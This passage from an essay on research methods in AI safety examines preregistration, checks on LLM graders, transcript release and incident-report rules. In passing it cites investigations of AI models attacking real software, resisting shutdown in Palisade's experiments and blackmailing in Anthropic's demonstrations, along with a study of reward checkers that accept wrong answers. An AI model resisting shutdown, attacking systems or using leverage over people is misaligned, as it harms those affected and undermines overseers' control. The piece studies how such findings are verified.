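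Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty. This figure isn't comparable with Bean and colleagues' result, because most of these benchmarks acknowledged uncertainty in a disclaimer, whereas Bean and colleagues counted papers that calculated something. Yu and colleagues also found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. They describe their counts as indicative. Incident investigators leave the same gap when they warn that a grader may be wrong but don't estimate how often.

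The best figures on how often researchers check LLM graders come from outside AI safety. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on tasks such as translation, summarisation and dialogue. Of the 679 that used an LLM as a judge, 254 (37%) compared its verdicts with human ones. The abstract's figure of fewer than 8% is a share of all 3,334 papers, including those that used no LLM judge.

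Yang and colleagues also used an LLM to do the counting. When researchers read 90 of the papers, they agreed with the LLM 89% of the time about whether a paper contained such a comparison. If the errors all went in one direction, the 37% would change by about seven points. The missing checks could matter a good deal, because the LLM judges often agreed poorly with people on specific qualities. The median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower.

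Psychologists have been surveyed about their research practices, but no comparable count seems to exist of how often safety researchers release transcripts or report failed prompts. Vaccaro cites a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec as evidence that questionable practices were routine in psychology. Of the more than 2,000 psychologists who answered, about two-thirds admitted leaving some of a study's measures out of the published report. The investigator in the deleted-log case did the same when she reported only the omission.

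That survey has problems too. It asked whether people had *ever* done these practices, so someone who left out a measure once in forty papers counts the same as someone who does so in every paper. Most of the psychologists invited did not reply, and some omissions are harmless. A survey of safety researchers would be more useful if it asked about their latest paper, including how many prompts they tried and how many they reported.

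### Safety studies that registered a plan

At least six AI papers from 2026 describe registered studies, in addition to Gringras and Navaie's. *IatroBench* measures how often models leave out medical information that a person needs. *Alignment Backfire* tests safety instructions on groups of AI agents in 16 languages, and *Wrong with Confidence* measures hallucination and overconfidence. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studies training in which the program that checks a model's answers sometimes accepts wrong ones. The other two papers study research itself. *Auditing the Audit* looks for failures in methods of checking benchmarks, and *Frontier Lag* examines how academic papers misrepresent what AI can do.

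Eight papers show that registration exists in AI safety research, but it could still be "virtually non-existent". Registered studies are easy to find because they are labelled as registered, sometimes in the title. Nobody has counted the unregistered safety papers from the same year, so the rate of registration can't be calculated from these eight.

These papers also use "preregistered" to mean different things. *Alignment Backfire* comes closest to exploring first, then fixing a plan, then testing it. It labels its first study exploratory, and registered its second after an exploratory stage and before the confirmatory one. *Frontier Lag* reports that its registration was dated before its preprint appeared, which alone does not establish that the plan came before the data. *Auditing the Audit* kept its plan in a code repository and withheld the link so that reviewers would not learn who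 wrote the paper. It gives an identifier for the exact version of the plan, but readers can't compare the plan with the results until the repository is public.

Most of the plans changed during the research. *Wrong with Confidence* lists nine deviations, including new labels for 247 answers and a second round of data collection. *IatroBench* registered a rule to exclude empty replies but counted GPT-5.2's empty replies as serious omissions. Under the registered rule, five of the six models met the paper's criterion for withholding information, and GPT-5.2 did not (p = .08). Either rule is defensible, since an empty reply withholds information but may only be a technical failure. The paper reports both versions side by side.

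When these studies fell short of their plans, the missing part was often human work. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two raters were supposed to score every answer, but each scored half, with 600 answers in common. *Auditing the Audit* dropped the human audit that would have tested whether its main measure was valid. Its planned fallback was to give the measure a more modest name and withdraw the claims that depended on the audit. Navaie's pilot went ahead without the second coder that the full study requires. Human grading is far more expensive than rerunning a model, so a plan that depends on it should specify what happens if graders are not available.

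### Five investigations compared

The table covers the three incident investigations and two demonstrations discussed earlier. "Not stated" means the report does not mention the practice, and a dash means there is no clear answer.

| Investigation | Plan fixed beforehand | People checked the graders | Alternative measures reported | Transcripts public | Second team | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
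| Anthropic, September 2026, on its own incidents | Not stated | In part | Yes | One in full | METR, not yet published | Models only |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, on the attack during AISI's test | Not for the replay; outcome stages for the 100 scenarios | Yes, for the 100 scenarios | Yes | Excerpts | Anthropic, in close contact; METR, not yet published | Models only |
| Wijk and colleagues, on the Hugging Face attack | Questions, but no measures | In part; error rates not stated | Yes | Thirty passages | OpenAI, in its own report | — |
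| Palisade Research, on shutdown | — | — | Yes, in over 100 experiments | Yes | Google DeepMind, in a similar set-up | — |
| Anthropic, on blackmail | — | — | Some | — | Outside critics, with altered scenarios | — |

Five prominent cases are not enough to estimate how common these practices are across the field, and several table cells summarise judgements that another reader might make differently. For example, "Models only" means that Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single outputs without the rest of the run, and that one of AISI's graders did not see the model's reasoning. Neither step hid the outcome from the people who chose the measures.

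All five investigators reported at least some results that complicated their main finding, which many psychology papers once failed to do. None is known to have published a full analysis plan in advance.

### What incident rules ask for

Navaie compares a proposed code for safety research with three general frameworks for managing AI risk: the framework from NIST, the US standards agency; the international standard ISO 42001; and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. All three deal with testing or assessing AI systems, but Navaie lists registered analysis plans among the things the new code would add.

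Rules for incident reports mainly cover facts. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are to report the dates of a serious incident, the harm, the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies as reportable, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither requires an analysis plan.

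That is reasonable for dates and harms, which investigators can establish from records, but less so for a root cause, because an investigator can choose among many measures before settling on an explanation. It would help if the form also asked which measures investigators chose before opening the data and which they chose afterwards. Choosing all of them afterwards would be acceptable, but the regulator would then know to treat the explanation as exploratory. The EU code already has developers send an initial report and then fuller ones, so they could include an analysis plan with the first report and follow it in the next.

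### Speed, secrecy and rewards

The first reports lacked a detailed plan because they were urgent. Anthropic published its July account a week after starting its review. According to Anthropic, AISI published its first report on August 4, a week after the tests ended. But Anthropic's fuller account came 41 days after its first, and AISI's came 80 days after. For these later accounts, both teams had hypotheses and were designing new experiments, so they could have written down their measures before running the experiments.

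Secrecy explains missing transcripts better than it explains missing analysis plans. The log of a real attack may contain a victim's data, stolen credentials or a working method of intrusion. Palisade's maths quizzes contained no such material, and Palisade released everything. A list of measures seldom reveals anything sensitive, and when it does, a team can publish a hash of it instead. Navaie proposes that researchers who have to keep material private list what they are withholding and why, offer a route to access and say when they will reconsider. Outsiders would then at least know which checks they cannot make.

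Conferences have done little to encourage preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams point to preregistration workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2020 and 2021, which drew few submissions compared with the main conference. The number of papers in computing rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 20% in psychology. Reviewers with more papers to read have less time to check each one against a preregistered plan.

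Venues can probably change researchers' habits, though. The number of NeurIPS papers that mention GitHub, a code-sharing site, changed most when the conference opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. The track may have attracted papers that would have shared code anyway, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A conference rule would not apply to most incident reports, because developers and institutes publish them on their own websites. An access agreement could do more, for example by requiring outside investigators to record their definitions before they receive a second batch of transcripts.

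A laboratory that adopts stricter rules alone pays for extra documentation and outside checks while its competitors do not. Navaie therefore treats adoption as a coordination problem. One proposed remedy is a lottery that sends a fixed share of major safety claims to an independent team for verification. Because the draw is random, a laboratory could not submit only its strongest results.

Reluctance to wait for a plan is partly justified, because other developers need to know within days if a model has attacked a real person's software. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated. This advice is sensible for deciding what to investigate.

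A warning attracts attention, but a follow-up that finds nothing usually does not. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams observe that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, which take time to write up and bring few citations. Suppose 20 teams each test a harmless model for a new kind of misbehaviour, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, one team will have something alarming to publish, and readers will probably never hear from the other 19. If all 20 had registered their tests, anyone could look up how many teams had run one.
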